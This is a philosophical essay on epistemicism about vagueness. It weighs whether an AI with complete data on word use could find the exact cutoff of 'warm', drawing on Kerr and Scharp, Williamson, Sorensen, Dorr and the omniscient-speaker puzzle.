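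Kerr and Scharp's closest real example is plant identification. Programs trained on labelled plant collections, such as one published by botanists at an arboretum in Nanking, can classify plants better than many experts. Kerr and Scharp describe a plant that is an orchid, though nobody knows it. Experts know its genetics and biochemistry, but not enough about how people use "orchid" to classify it. A program trained on experts' classifications predicts that the plant is an orchid. According to Kerr and Scharp, people now know that it is one, and "orchid" has become less vague. They contrast this with a second plant, for which experts know all the relevant facts about how people use the word but have not yet done the genetic tests. Testing that plant is ordinary science and doesn't change how vague "orchid" is.

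The contrast is useful, but the example assumes what it should show. To find out that a program classifies better than an expert, we need cases where we know the right answer independently. In Kerr and Scharp's own illustration, a program is right about 95% of photographs of cats and people are right about 90%, but measuring this requires someone to know which photographs contain a cat. If experts with all the biological facts cannot say whether the plant is an orchid, we have no answer to check the program against. Its success on clear cases gives some reason to trust it on doubtful ones, but two programs could agree on every labelled plant and disagree about this one.

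Technological epistemicism has a cautious and a bold version. In the cautious version, more data and better ways of processing it give us more precise knowledge of what our words mean. In the bold version, we or some intelligent entity like us will eventually eliminate every borderline case. Kerr and Scharp do not know whether the bold version is true. They suspect there are several kinds of vagueness, which they illustrate with "red". One thing might be red although nobody can tell, because we lack data on how people use the word. For a second, our use of "red" might not settle whether it is red, though we could have used the word in a way that did. For a third, the world itself might be indeterminate, so that no way of using "red" could have settled it.

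More data would help only with the first of these. If Kerr and Scharp are right about the other two, "red" has a sharper boundary than we now know of but not a completely sharp one, so there would be no exact cutoff for an AI to find, even if it had every fact about the word's use. They do not argue for this view, but it departs further from epistemicism than anything they say about data.

Some designs for AI systems treat human wishes much as Kerr and Scharp treat words. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) connects epistemicism with designs in which a machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, the machine is uncertain at first what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Such a machine would treat "keep the office warm" as having a definite meaning it has not yet learned, and would narrow down the possibilities by watching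 the designer. This approach makes sense if technological epistemicism is true of the designer's word "warm". Williamson's epistemicism supports it less, because it implies that there is a cutoff but not that any amount of watching would reveal it.

### Whether anyone could survey use

The first of the four obstacles is that we do not know the whole pattern of use. Kerr and Scharp answer that companies already record a great deal of it and that machine learning can process these records. They think enough of the relevant data would support generalisations about the rest, so nobody needs every utterance. They add that if meaning also depends on mental states, technology can detect those too. Some programs can identify people's personality traits from their Facebook "likes" better than close friends can, and others can infer beliefs, desires and intentions.

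Kerr and Scharp find two claims in what Williamson says about surveying use, that nobody can know the whole pattern and that nobody can make each of their own uses of a word fit it. They argue that if the first claim fails, so does the second, because the first is the only reason Williamson gives for it. But a person with the complete record of use would still not know what it required them to say at 20.4 degrees unless they also knew the rule by which use determines meaning. People also speak largely from habit, without consulting a record. An AI could consult the record before every sentence, so it would help the AI more than the workers.

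Epistemicists also count what people are disposed to say as part of the pattern of use, so a recording of every utterance would leave much of the pattern out. Most English speakers have never said anything about an office at 20.4 degrees. Two of them could have identical records of speech even though one would call that office warm and the other would not.

Kerr and Scharp accept the objection that dispositions fix meaning, but reply that it makes no difference because not all dispositions matter. It matters whether people are disposed to agree that if someone breaks a window then the window breaks, but not whether they are disposed to call certain windows "doors". This reply doesn't explain how recordings would capture the dispositions that matter. Their best answer would be that an AI could infer people's dispositions from what they have said, or ask them.

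For the toy majority rule, we can calculate how close this would get. Suppose the temperatures at which people start calling an office warm are spread evenly between 17.4 and 23.4 degrees, so the majority's cutoff is 20.4. An AI predicts each person's threshold from recorded speech. If its errors are random, they almost entirely cancel out over a billion speakers. But perhaps people who post about offices feel warm more readily than the rest, so the AI overestimates the share who would say "warm" by one percentage point at every temperature near the middle. It will then put the cutoff at 20.34, because 1% of the six-degree spread is 0.06 degrees. More data of the same kind would not correct this error.

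Such an AI would not know the exact cutoff, but it would be in far less doubt than the workers, for whom the cutoff could be anywhere from 20.1 to 20.7. Wright observes that explaining why we cannot know where a cutoff is does not by itself explain why we cannot know where it is not. If the AI knew that the majority rule was correct and that its own error was less than a tenth of a degree, it could know that the cutoff was not 20.1. The cautious version of technological epistemicism requires only this. But random errors are easier to remove than systematic ones, and how far vagueness could shrink depends on finding the systematic ones.

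### Use that could easily have been different

The second obstacle is semantic plasticity, the idea that if people had used "warm" slightly differently, its cutoff would have been slightly different. Kerr and Scharp deny that such a slight change in use would change the meaning. They think that Williamson has an "expansive view of the data", on which a very large share of what people say with a word helps to fix its meaning. They argue that linguists who study meaning rely on much narrower evidence. One influential textbook, by David Dowty and colleagues, says that theories of meaning should account for speakers' judgements of "synonymy, entailment, contradiction, and so on". To change what "break" means, people would have to do something like accept "Heather broke the window" while rejecting "The window broke". That would take massive changes in how people speak, so it doesn't happen in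 any nearby situation. If Kerr and Scharp are right, "20.5 degrees is warm" could not easily have expressed something false.

This works well for "break" but less well for "warm". English speakers agree that any office warmer than a warm one is warm, and that a warm office is not cold. They would agree on both points whether the cutoff was 20.4 degrees or 20.6. So these judgements make the meaning of "warm" stable, but only because they don't determine the cutoff.

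Kerr and Scharp also include patterns of classification (which things people apply the word to), which could help to fix a cutoff. But if the cutoff depends on exactly how many people call an office warm, a few people speaking differently can move it, and the obstacle returns. They reply that a pattern can stay the same through small changes in the uses that make it up, as a ship survives the replacement of some planks. But a pattern that survives such changes may be too coarse to select 20.4 over 20.5 as the cutoff.

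Kerr and Scharp could escape this dilemma if the rule that determines meaning from use gave the same exact cutoff for many slightly different patterns of use. For example, the rule could round the majority's tipping point to the nearest whole degree. The cutoff would then be 20 whether the tipping point was 20.3 or 20.4, and a small change in use would rarely move it. But this rule would usually give a different cutoff if we measured in Fahrenheit, and it is hard to see why the meaning of "warm" should depend on a choice of scale. Kerr and Scharp do not propose any rule of this kind, so their answer to the second obstacle is incomplete for "warm".

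Kerr and Scharp face a similar worry about orchids. If a botanist had classified one plant differently, the program would have learned something different, and "orchid" might have applied to slightly different plants. Kerr and Scharp answer that the botanist would have been mistaken, since the plant would still be an orchid. For "orchid" to mean something else, the whole field of botany would have to be different. This is convincing because botanists are trying to describe something that does not depend on what they say. If one office worker refused to call 20.5 degrees warm, we might also say that the worker was mistaken. But if enough speakers agreed with that worker, nothing like a plant's ancestry would show that they were all wrong.

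### Whether Kerr and Scharp refute epistemicism

Kerr and Scharp write that if anyone could collect enough data to reduce the vagueness of one word even slightly, that would be "enough to refute epistemicism". But suppose the heating AI works out that 20.5 degrees is warm and tells no one. This does not contradict anything Williamson has said. The AI has greater powers than the workers, so the case is borderline for them but not for it.

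Now suppose the AI tells the workers that 20.5 degrees is warm, and they come to know this because they have good reason to trust it. That temperature is then no longer a borderline case for them. Williamson's theory does not require a word's borderline cases to stay the same. The story does conflict with his remark, which Kerr and Scharp quote, that you could not know all the details of the pattern of use. But that remark, made in 1994, is about what people could do, and an epistemicist can give it up without giving up cutoffs, safety or plasticity.

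Kerr and Scharp's first two theses therefore differ less than they seem to. The first is that epistemicism is true and vagueness is ending, and the second is that epistemicism is false and vagueness persists but can shrink. They prefer the second because they think vagueness can remain even if somebody could obtain the relevant knowledge. That is reasonable, since the workers would go on hesitating. But an epistemicist who follows page 212 can say the same, because the case is still borderline for the workers. Kerr and Scharp also write that technology might eliminate this kind of vagueness "for those with access to the technology", which makes vagueness relative to a knower, as Williamson does.

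Kerr and Scharp's argument has more force against Sorensen, who counts only absolute borderline cases as vagueness. On his view, if an AI settled whether an office at 20.5 degrees was warm, 20.5 degrees would never have been a vague case. If it went on to settle every case, "warm" would turn out never to have been vague. Williamson was neutral on whether a knower with enough data and computing power could find out more about where cutoffs lie. Kerr and Scharp claim that it could, which might well be true but does not refute him.

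Epistemicists do not seem to have published a reply. Watson (2026) still describes borderline truths as unknowable without saying to whom. But on Watson's version of epistemicism, the obstacle would apply to AIs too. On this view, warm temperatures are scattered so finely through the grey zone that any two temperatures in it may have infinitely many warm ones between them, and infinitely many that are not warm. A thermometer accurate to a billionth of a degree would leave both kinds within its margin of error. An AI with complete knowledge of use and of the rule might know that exactly 19.3 degrees is warm but be unable to tell whether the office is warm.

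## The views on which no knower could find a cutoff

If an AI could not find Watson's scattered boundary, it would be because it lacked a good enough thermometer. Roy Sorensen thinks "warm" has an exact cutoff that not even an omniscient being could know, so no improvement of any kind would help. Other philosophers agree that no being could name the cutoff, but they think this is because there is no hidden fact to know.

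### Sorensen's absolute borderline cases

Sorensen counts only absolute borderline cases, the ones no method could settle, as vagueness. In *Knowledge and Vagueness* (2005), he contrasts an archaeologist's uncertainty about which stones are tools, which a microscope may resolve, with the question of how many years the Middle Ages lasted. A better instrument would not help with the second question, because we do not know what would count as a correct answer.

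A method may exist even if we cannot imagine one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on vagueness mentions the question of where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable, but one can find the tail by following the rib cage down to its end. So Sorensen needs a positive reason to think that any borderline case is absolute. That reason must also cover beings quite unlike us, which he thinks Williamson's explanation does not. He remarks that it leaves open whether other hominids, with different cognitive capacities from ours, knew the cutoffs of some vague words.

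Sorensen extends ignorance of the cutoff to an omniscient being. His example in *Vagueness and Contradiction* (2001) is "noonish". According to Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*, Sorensen holds that not "even God" can know whether 932 seconds after noon is noonish. He has two arguments for this.

On one of these views, Sorensen's, being competent with a vague word rules out knowing its cutoff. The series of offices from 24.0 degrees to 10.0 gives us 140 statements of the form "If an office at this temperature is warm, so is an office a tenth of a degree cooler". If there is a single cutoff, 139 of them are true and one is false. Sorensen holds that anyone competent with "warm" must believe all 140, including the false one, and a being that believes the false one does not know where the cutoff is.

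Weatherson takes Sorensen's reason for believing all 140 to be that doing so brings many true beliefs and only one false one. That might be a good reason for someone who cannot tell which one is false, but God presumably can. Even we could suspend judgement instead. Weatherson adds that an epistemicist in particular should find it implausible that God cannot know more about our language than we do. This seems right. An AI that accepted 139 of the statements and rejected one would agree with us about every office on which we agree with each other, so it is hard to see what it would have failed to learn about the word, except perhaps our one false belief.

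### Truths that nothing makes true

Sorensen's other argument is more interesting, though he admits it is speculative. A truthmaker is whatever makes a statement true. For example, the truthmaker for "humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor seven million years ago" is a particular primate from which both descended. Sorensen thinks we can learn that a statement is true only by being suitably related to its truthmaker, in this case perhaps through fossils and DNA. So if a truth had no truthmaker, nobody could come to know it.

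Sorensen uses a card to argue that some truths have no truthmaker, meaning that nothing makes them true. On each side is the sentence "The sentence on the other side of this card is false". If both sentences were true, both would be false, and if both were false, both would be true. So if they are true or false at all, one is true and the other is false. But the two sides are exactly alike, and anything that could make one sentence true would equally make the other true. Sorensen concludes that the true one, whichever it is, has no truthmaker. He proposes that borderline truths also lack truthmakers. If an office at 20.4 degrees is a borderline case of "warm" and is in fact warm, nothing makes it true that it is warm.

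Sorensen has an unusual answer to the most common complaint about cutoffs. Suppose an office at 20.4 degrees is warm and one at 20.3 is not. Critics ask what could make "warm" true of the first office and false of the second. Williamson answers that our use of the word does, in some way too complicated for us to follow. Sorensen agrees with the critics that nothing could, but he denies that the two offices must therefore be alike, as Jago (2013) explains in *The Problem with Truthmaker-Gap Epistemicism*. One is warm and the other is not, without anything making it so. Anyone who believed that the cutoff was 20.4 would be right only by luck, however much they learned. Sorensen calls such truths "epistemic islands".

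The obvious objection is that truth must depend on how the world is. If two possible worlds were alike in every fact, it seems the same statements would have to be true in both. Sorensen rejects this principle and treats borderline truths as counterexamples to it. According to Jago, this commits him to saying that the cutoff could have been elsewhere even if nothing else had been different. An office at 20.3 degrees could then be warm in one world and not in another, though the inhabitants of both spoke, thought and felt in exactly the same ways. An AI with a complete record of use, people's dispositions and everything else in its world would know only what the two worlds have in common, so it could not tell which one it was in.

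So if Sorensen is right, the ignorance is not a human limit. But a lot depends on the card, and one could say that neither of its sentences is true or false, in which case it is no precedent for anything. Woodbridge and Armour-Garb (2005) raise a different objection in *Semantic Pathology and the Open Pair*. Suppose both sides of the card carry this sentence: "If the sentence on the other side is true, then this one is false and that one has no truthmaker." Once again, exactly one of them must be true. If it is the front, then the back is false, so its second half, that the back is false and the front has no truthmaker, must be false. Since the back is false, the front must have a truthmaker. So the true side has a truthmaker, yet we are just as unable to say which side is true. A missing truthmaker therefore doesn't explain our ignorance about this card, which makes it less likely that one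 explains our ignorance in Sorensen's original case.

Jago's own objection concerns the edges of the borderline zone. Nobody can say exactly where the doubtful offices begin, any more than where the warm ones end, and Sorensen accepts that "borderline" is itself vague. On his account, an office is clearly warm if something makes it true that it is warm, and borderline if nothing makes it true or false. Jago argues that whether something makes it true can never be a borderline question:

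1. If a truthmaker exists, it makes true the statement that it exists. So its existence is clear.
2. A truthmaker could not have existed without making its statement true. On Sorensen's account, what could not have been otherwise is never borderline, since borderline truths could have gone the other way with all the facts the same. So it is also clear that the truthmaker makes the statement true.
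3. So if an office is clearly warm, it is clear that it is clearly warm.

Suppose it is unclear whether an office at 21 degrees is clearly warm. Step 3 then implies that the office is not clearly warm, even though we assumed this was unclear.

Step 2 also causes trouble for the office example. If 20.5 degrees is warm, it is necessarily warm, so by step 2 it is not a borderline case. Weatherson notices a related difficulty. On a common view, a truthmaker for a statement is anything whose existence guarantees that the statement is true, so everything is a truthmaker for a necessary truth. Perhaps Sorensen could say instead that nothing makes it true that "warm" has its actual meaning rather than a slightly stricter one. But then he has to deny that use settles what words mean, which was the epistemicist's main answer to where cutoffs come from. Neither of Sorensen's arguments gives much reason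 to think that an omniscient being would not know the cutoff if there were one.

### Hesitation without ignorance

The other group thinks that we are not missing anything. We are reluctant to say whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full", or whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy. According to Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, only the second reluctance comes from ignorance. Someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass would still be reluctant to answer yes or no.

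Dorr explains this with an imaginary language of two words. Two explorers look for fruit trees in different parts of a jungle, and when one finds a tree, the only noises they can make are a hoot, which makes the hearer expect more fruit, and a yelp, which makes the hearer expect less. These expectations change smoothly, so the hearer never thinks it much more likely that the tree has 70 pieces of fruit than that it has 71. Suppose that both explorers reason perfectly, each wants only to give the other true beliefs, and the finder knows exactly how much fruit there is. A middling tree is still a hard case, since a hoot will make the hearer expect too much fruit and a yelp too little. The finder knows everything about the tree, though the choice would be easier if the finder also knew exactly how the hearer would react.

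Suppose the hearer can see that the other explorer has found a tree, but not how much fruit is on it. The finder can then keep quiet without hiding the discovery. The hearer will expect silence about middling trees, and so will take a hoot to mean that the tree is not middling. This makes hooting at a middling tree even more misleading, which gives the finder even more reason to keep quiet. The finder therefore says nothing about a tree with 65 pieces of fruit, despite knowing everything about it.

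English speakers are in much the same position. Suppose a colleague on the phone asks the heating AI whether the office is warm, and the AI knows that it is at exactly 19 degrees. "Yes" might make the colleague expect about 22 degrees, and "no" might suggest 16. The AI would do better to say "sort of" or give the temperature. "I don't know" would be misleading, because the colleague would conclude that the thermometer was broken. But if the thermometer were accurate only to half a degree, "I don't know" would be the right answer to whether the office is at least 19.2 degrees. Dorr makes the same comparison between asking whether the glass is pretty full and asking whether it is at least 65% full.

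One worry about this explanation is that people avoid misleading answers for many reasons. If a glass contains a few drops of water, saying only that there is water in it would be misleading but true. Dorr, following the philosopher David Lewis, appeals to the conventions that make up a language. The conventions of English permit us to say that there is water in the glass and forbid us to say that there is none. In a borderline case of "pretty full", there is no such asymmetry between the sentence and its negation. So Dorr counts a sentence as determinately true if the conventions permit it and forbid its negation, and as indeterminate if neither it nor its negation is determinately true. On this view, vagueness depends on what the conventions settle, and an AI that knew them perfectly would know that they do not settle whether 19 degrees is warm.

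Dorr accepts classical logic, so he agrees that an office at 19 degrees is either warm or not warm, and he is committed to a last warm office in the series. In his view these statements are true, but we avoid making them because they invite the question "Which?" and we have no good answer, not even "I don't know". We do not mind such statements when we really are ignorant. Dorr imagines scientists who dissect an alien, find that its eyes are sensitive to unusually long wavelengths, and announce that its sun must be red or orange. Nobody would object, because "I don't know" would be a good answer to "Which?"

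This seems to expose him to his own argument from excluded middle, which concludes that there is something about the office we do not know. Dorr remarks in his seminar notes that Williamson never considers rejecting the premise that we do not know whether it is warm. Dorr rejects it. On his view, it is indeterminate whether the office is warm, and also whether the AI knows that it is warm. If this sounds strange, he suggests asking people whether they *think* the office is warm. They will probably hedge just as they do when asked whether it is.

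Dorr's main reason for holding this view is that the alternative has absurd consequences. Since it is vague exactly which particles belong to a person's body, we would have to say that each of us has a mass to the nearest gram but that nobody could ever find out what it is, however accurately they weighed us. Most people will find this hard to believe, but an epistemicist already accepts it. The jungle example doesn't refute epistemicism either. An epistemicist can accept that the finder keeps quiet for the reason Dorr gives, and add that there is an exact number of pieces of fruit above which a hoot is true. But the example does show that people would hesitate over borderline cases even if they were not ignorant of anything. So the office workers' hesitation is not good evidence of a hidden fact, and the epistemicist has to rely on the arguments from logic.

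### Questioning omniscient beings

One of Williamson's arguments is meant to work even against theorists who deny that ignorance has anything to do with vagueness. In his 1994 book (pp. 198–201) he imagines questioning omniscient beings. Suppose a hundred of them speak English and want to cooperate. We show them the offices in order, starting at 24.0 degrees, and ask each time whether the office is warm. They all say yes at first and have all stopped saying it by 10.0 degrees. If the meaning of "warm" gives them some discretion, we ask them to say yes only when they have to. Williamson argues that they would all stop at the same office. If he is right, they know of a boundary of which we are ignorant.

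In his seminar notes, Dorr gives a simplified version of the reasoning. We tell the beings to say yes if and only if the office is warm. If they all obey, each says yes if and only if the office is warm, so at every temperature either all of them say yes or none of them does.

Dorr objects that the beings may have no way of definitely obeying. If 19 degrees is a borderline case, a being that says yes there has neither clearly followed nor clearly broken the instruction, and the same is true of a being that stays quiet. There is no reason to expect cooperative beings to react the same way to such an instruction. The proof that they all agree works if we define a cooperative being as one that acts only on the desire to obey. But then, if the beings differ at 19 degrees, it will be indeterminate which of them were cooperative.

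In *Vagueness and the mind of God*, Hawthorne (2005) answers Williamson on behalf of supervaluationism. Supervaluationists hold that there are many admissible ways to make a vague word precise. On their view, a statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. If every cutoff from 17 to 20.5 degrees is admissible, "An office at 19 degrees is warm" is neither true nor false. "There is a last warm office in the series" is true, because every admissible cutoff produces one, but no particular office is definitely the last. God does not know which office is last, because there is nothing to know. Supervaluationists usually add that "admissible" is vague too, since otherwise there would be an exact point at which offices stopped being definitely warm.

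In Hawthorne's account, God knows all and only the things that are definitely so. God would be uncooperative if he said yes when the office was not warm, or failed to say yes when it was. So if God is cooperative, it is definite that he says yes if and only if the office is warm. When it is borderline whether the office is warm, it must therefore also be borderline whether God says yes. Hawthorne concludes that as the offices got cooler, God's "yes" would gradually change until he was definitely no longer saying it, with no clear point at which he stopped.

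Dorr's notes give a reason to doubt that fading would help. Suppose a being mumbles at 19 degrees, so that it is unclear whether the noise was a "yes". We could make "says yes" precise in a way that counts the mumble or in a way that doesn't, and this choice is independent of how we make "warm" precise. We could therefore count the mumble as a "yes" and put the cutoff for "warm" at 20, in which case the being would have disobeyed. Hawthorne needs the two kinds of unclarity to match exactly, and mumbling does not by itself make them match.

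The philosopher Elisa Paganini has a more basic objection, that a supervaluationist should not accept Hawthorne's account of cooperation. If an office at 19 degrees is definitely a borderline case, God knows that it is. His most helpful answer is then "It's borderline", which is definitely not a "yes", even a faded one. So perhaps a cooperative God should say what is definitely so. He would say "yes" for the offices that are definitely warm, "borderline" for those that are definitely borderline, "borderline borderline" for those on the edge of that category, and so on.

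Paganini argues that even these instructions cannot cover every case. If every office fell definitely into one of these categories, there would be a sharp line somewhere in the series, which supervaluationists deny. So there must be some office, perhaps at 20.7 degrees, about which nothing definite can be said apart from logical truisms. We cannot tell God to stay silent at that office, because his silence would then be a sign that he had reached an office of that kind, and we would have to be able to say definitely what kind that was. Since no rule covers the office, no answer about it counts as cooperative, and God cannot be cooperative about the series as a whole. Paganini concludes that questioning omniscient beings counts neither for nor against supervaluationism. The supervaluationist does have to accept that something about vague words cannot be expressed.

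An epistemicist will say, with some justice, that if even God cannot follow a simple instruction, the problem lies with the theory that implies this and not with the test. But Williamson's test was supposed to give his opponents a reason to believe in a boundary, and the beings' agreement follows only if the instruction has one definitely right response to each office, which someone who doubts that there are cutoffs will also doubt. Asking the beings to use their discretion conservatively does not help, because they must then find where "warm" stops being mandatory instead of where it stops being true, and that line may be just as blurred. So Paganini seems right that the test decides nothing, though Dorr's simpler objection is enough to show it.

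### Asking the AI for the exact temperature

Suppose the designer asks a superhuman AI for the exact temperature at which an office stops being warm. The AI knows everything about how people use the word "warm" and answers as helpfully as it can.

If Sorensen is right, the AI should say that there is a cutoff temperature but that neither it nor any later model will ever know what that temperature is. If the AI names 20.4 degrees, it might be correct, but only by luck. Williamson's argument about omniscient beings implies that an AI that knew everything could name the cutoff. But this AI knows everything only about use, and his theory leaves open whether it could also know the rule by which use determines meaning.

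If Dorr is right, "I don't know" is the wrong answer, because it would lead the designer to look for a better-informed AI. The AI should instead describe how people use "warm" less as the temperature falls, perhaps by saying that hardly anyone would object to the word at 21 degrees, hardly anyone would use it at 17, and the conventions do not settle the cases in between. A supervaluationist would also expect the AI to refuse to name a number, but to admit, if pressed, that some temperature in the series is the last warm one. MacFarlane, who thinks of vagueness as indecision about where to draw lines, would expect the AI to find that the designer has not decided.

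The designer might try to get round this by asking the AI about one office after another, as Williamson does with his omniscient beings. If the AI can only print "yes" or "no", its answers would change at an exact point, because it could not give Hawthorne's fading "yes". But this would show very little, because a machine that has to give one of two answers will switch at some point whether or not the word has a cutoff. Similarly, the AI has to turn the heating on at some exact temperature. If it does so at 19.5 degrees, it has chosen a sensible policy, and everyone in this dispute can agree that it need not have discovered anything about "warm".

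The designer could also adopt the AI's figure and tell everyone in the building that from now on "warm" means 19.5 degrees or more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's article, such a stipulation changes the subject to one that merely sounds the same. The office would have an exact rule, and the AI would know it, but the original instruction to keep the office warm would be as vague as before.

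## Whether a knower that follows every change in use still needs a margin

If the designer rules that "warm" means 19.5 degrees or more, the AI knows the new cutoff because the designer has told it. Knowing the cutoff that "warm" already has is harder. Williamson thinks people cannot know it because they would have made the same judgements even if the word had meant something slightly different. An AI that worked out the cutoff from use might escape this obstacle, since its answer would change whenever the cutoff did.

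### Seven close cases

In the office example the cutoff is 20.4 degrees, but small differences in use could have put it anywhere from 20.1 to 20.7. We can compare what different knowers would say in seven of these possible cases, a tenth of a degree apart. This is an illustration with invented figures. It assumes that the toy majority rule is correct, and that the temperatures at which people start to call an office warm are spread evenly from 17.4 to 23.4 degrees. In the other six cases the whole spread is slightly higher or lower.

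A person who has settled on 20.4 would not have noticed these differences in use, so they would have said 20.4 in all seven cases. An AI that knows the whole pattern of use and the majority rule would count speakers in each case and name the right temperature every time.

A third knower is an AI that knows just as much about use but chose its rule by tossing a coin. Heads meant the majority rule, and tails meant a rule that "warm" applies only where at least 55% of speakers would use it. The coin came up heads, so this AI also puts the cutoff at 20.4. Tails would have led it to put the cutoff 0.3 degrees too high, which is 5% of the six-degree spread.

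| Cutoff | Person who settled on 20.4 | AI that knows the rule | AI whose coin came up tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.1 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| 20.2 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.5 |
| 20.3 | 20.4 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 20.7 |
| 20.5 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| 20.6 | 20.4 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| 20.7 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 21.0 |

The person is right in one case out of seven, so their true belief that the cutoff is 20.4 is unsafe. The AI that knows the rule is right in all seven, and semantic plasticity gives no reason to deny that it knows the cutoff.

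The AI that tossed a coin is harder to classify. It too is right in all seven cases as long as the coin comes up heads. The rule also could not have been different if, as Yli-Vakkuri assumes, people who used all their words exactly as we do would have to mean what we mean. The AI's belief in the majority rule is then like a lucky guess that 1,003 is not prime, which could not have been false. But the AI could easily have reached a false belief by the same method, so it does not know the rule or the cutoff it worked out from the rule.

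An AI might be able to tell exactly how far each new utterance moves the cutoff, but have had to guess where the cutoff was when it started. If the guess was right, the AI will stay right, but only by luck. So following every change in use is not enough for knowledge. The AI also needs a good way of finding the rule or the starting point, and whether it could have one depends on what data on usage can reveal.

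### An AI with a small error

No real survey of use would be perfect. Suppose the AI knows the rule, but its estimate of the cutoff can be wrong by up to 0.05 degrees in either direction. It has a perfect thermometer and calls an office warm whenever the temperature is at or above its estimate.

If the office is at 20.67 degrees, the AI says that it is warm, which is true. But if the cutoff had been 20.7, the AI could have estimated it at 20.66 and falsely said the same thing. If the office is at 20.62, then in the case where the cutoff is 20.6, the AI could have estimated the cutoff at 20.64 and denied that the office was warm. Every temperature from 20.05 to 20.75 is within 0.05 degrees of one of the seven cutoffs. So if all seven cases count as close, then at nearly any temperature in that range there is a close case in which the AI might misjudge the office.

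If we add the cases in between, with cutoffs such as 20.65, then for every temperature from 20.1 to 20.7 there is a close case in which the AI might falsely make the same statement it actually makes. Workers with a perfect thermometer cannot know whether the office is warm in that same range. The AI can locate the cutoff to within 0.05 degrees and the workers only to within 0.3, but on this way of counting it knows no more than they do about whether any given office is warm.

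This is hard to believe. If a thermometer accurate to 0.05 degrees reads 24.0, we know that the office is above 20 degrees. We know this even if the office could easily have been at 19.98 and we might then have misread it as 20.01, because the reading would have been quite different from 24.0. A natural view is that a case is not close if the knower could tell it apart from the actual one. On this view, an AI that estimates the cutoff at 20.42 has to consider only cutoffs from 20.37 to 20.47, a margin of 0.05 degrees on either side. It can know that any office at 20.47 or above is warm and that any office below 20.37 is not.

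However, Williamson's treatment of mathematics shows that a case can matter even if the knower can tell it apart from the one being judged. Someone who irrationally decides that 1,003 is not prime understands that 1,009 is a different number, but their possible mistake about 1,009 still counts against their knowledge. Williamson says the person's choice "does not track their difference in truth value". So a knower's ability to tell two cases apart matters less than whether its judgements differ when the truth does.

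The AI can avoid the problem by giving no verdict when the temperature is within 0.05 degrees of its estimate of the cutoff. Whenever it calls an office warm, the temperature is at least 0.05 above its estimate, and the true cutoff is at most 0.05 above that estimate, so the office is warm. The same reasoning covers its statements that an office is not warm. It never says anything false in any of the seven cases or the cases in between, so its verdicts are safe even if all those cases count as close. It withholds judgment over a range of a tenth of a degree, whereas the workers are in doubt over six tenths.

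A knower that follows every change in use still needs a margin, but the size of that margin depends only on the knower's own error. It no longer depends on s in the earlier formula, the most by which the cutoff could easily have differed. An AI with zero error would need no margin.

The careful AI also has to be right about its own accuracy. If it took its error to be 0.02 degrees when it was really 0.05, it would sometimes judge cases too close to the boundary. If it arrived at the figure of 0.05 by luck, its method could easily have given it a wrong one. But it doesn't need to know its error exactly. An AI that allowed a margin of 0.1 degrees to be safe would lose only a little knowledge.

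The word "close" is also vague. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* points out that it can be indefinite whether two cases are similar enough for an error in one to count against the other, and quotes Williamson's remark that this vagueness "matches the vagueness in 'reliable' and in 'knows'". The limits of 20.1 and 20.7 are therefore less exact than the example makes them. If a case with a cutoff of 20.71 were also close, the workers would know slightly less than those limits imply. The paper adds that the range of close cases may be wider from one case than from another, much as two neighbours can disagree about whether they live near each other. An AI that followed every change in the use of "warm" but not of "know" might therefore say correctly which offices were warm but be unable to say exactly which ones it knew were warm.

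### The omniscient speaker

An AI that knows the whole pattern of use and the rule by which use determines meaning, and also talks with people, is an "omniscient speaker". Adam Sennet introduced this idea in 2012 as a puzzle for epistemicism, and Domosławski sets it out in detail. In the puzzle, a community's cutoff for "rich" is $40,000. One member, Barney, notices every use of the word and knows how use determines its meaning. He wants the cutoff to stay where it is, so whenever somebody says something that would move it, he gets somebody else to say something that moves it back. Nobody else knows about this. Jessica, another member, happens to believe that the cutoff is $40,000.

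Three claims about the story seem true:

1. "Rich" is not semantically plastic in this community, because Barney would correct any change in its meaning.
2. "Rich" is vague there, because everyone except Barney hesitates and disagrees over borderline cases just as we do.
3. Jessica does not know that the cutoff is $40,000.

But epistemicists usually hold that every vague word is semantically plastic, which conflicts with the first two claims taken together. They also explain ignorance like Jessica's by saying the cutoff could easily have been different. In her community it could not easily have been different, yet she seems ignorant in the same way as the office workers. If something else explains her ignorance, it may explain theirs too.

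Domosławski describes four replies open to epistemicists. The simplest is to insist that "rich" is plastic after all, at least for Jessica. Barney could have given up his scheme or chosen $40,001, and perhaps those possibilities count as close. This is hard to assess, because Williamson says that we cannot specify closeness without relying on our judgements about knowledge. Domosławski thinks the reply at best leaves it unclear whether epistemicists have a problem, and at worst looks desperate. It also seems to fail if we imagine that Barney is very stubborn.

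Another explanation relies less on plasticity. On this account, speakers are ignorant of the cutoff because they are insensitive both to how people use words and to how use determines meaning. If the cutoff could easily have moved, their beliefs are unsafe because they would have kept the same belief when it was false. Even if the cutoff is fixed, their beliefs are still unsafe because their method could easily have produced a different, false belief. Jessica, for example, guessed $40,000 and could as easily have guessed $40,001. Domosławski compares her with someone who guesses that Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, is true. Even if the conjecture is true and could not have been false, guessing could easily have led to error.

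Domosławski calls this the non-ambitious route, because it gives up the claim that plasticity explains every case of ignorance due to vagueness. He notes that it makes "definitely" harder to define. Epistemicists can define the word fairly simply if they need to consider only what a sentence would have meant in close cases, but on this route they must also consider which other beliefs a speaker could have reached by the same method. Williamson might not accept the change, because he seems to want plasticity to play some part in explaining every borderline case.

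A more radical proposal replaces safety with a condition about normal cases, on which one knows something only if it is true in all the relevant cases that are at least as normal as the actual one. Domosławski uses Duncan Pritchard's example of Temp, who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer while a demon adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are true and could not easily have been false, yet he doesn't seem to know the temperature. The normality condition explains this, because normally nobody adjusts a room to match its thermometer. Barney keeps Jessica's belief true in the same way that the demon keeps Temp's true. Normally the meaning of "rich" would change with use, just as a porcelain vase would normally break if dropped, even if a local god had decided to protect it.

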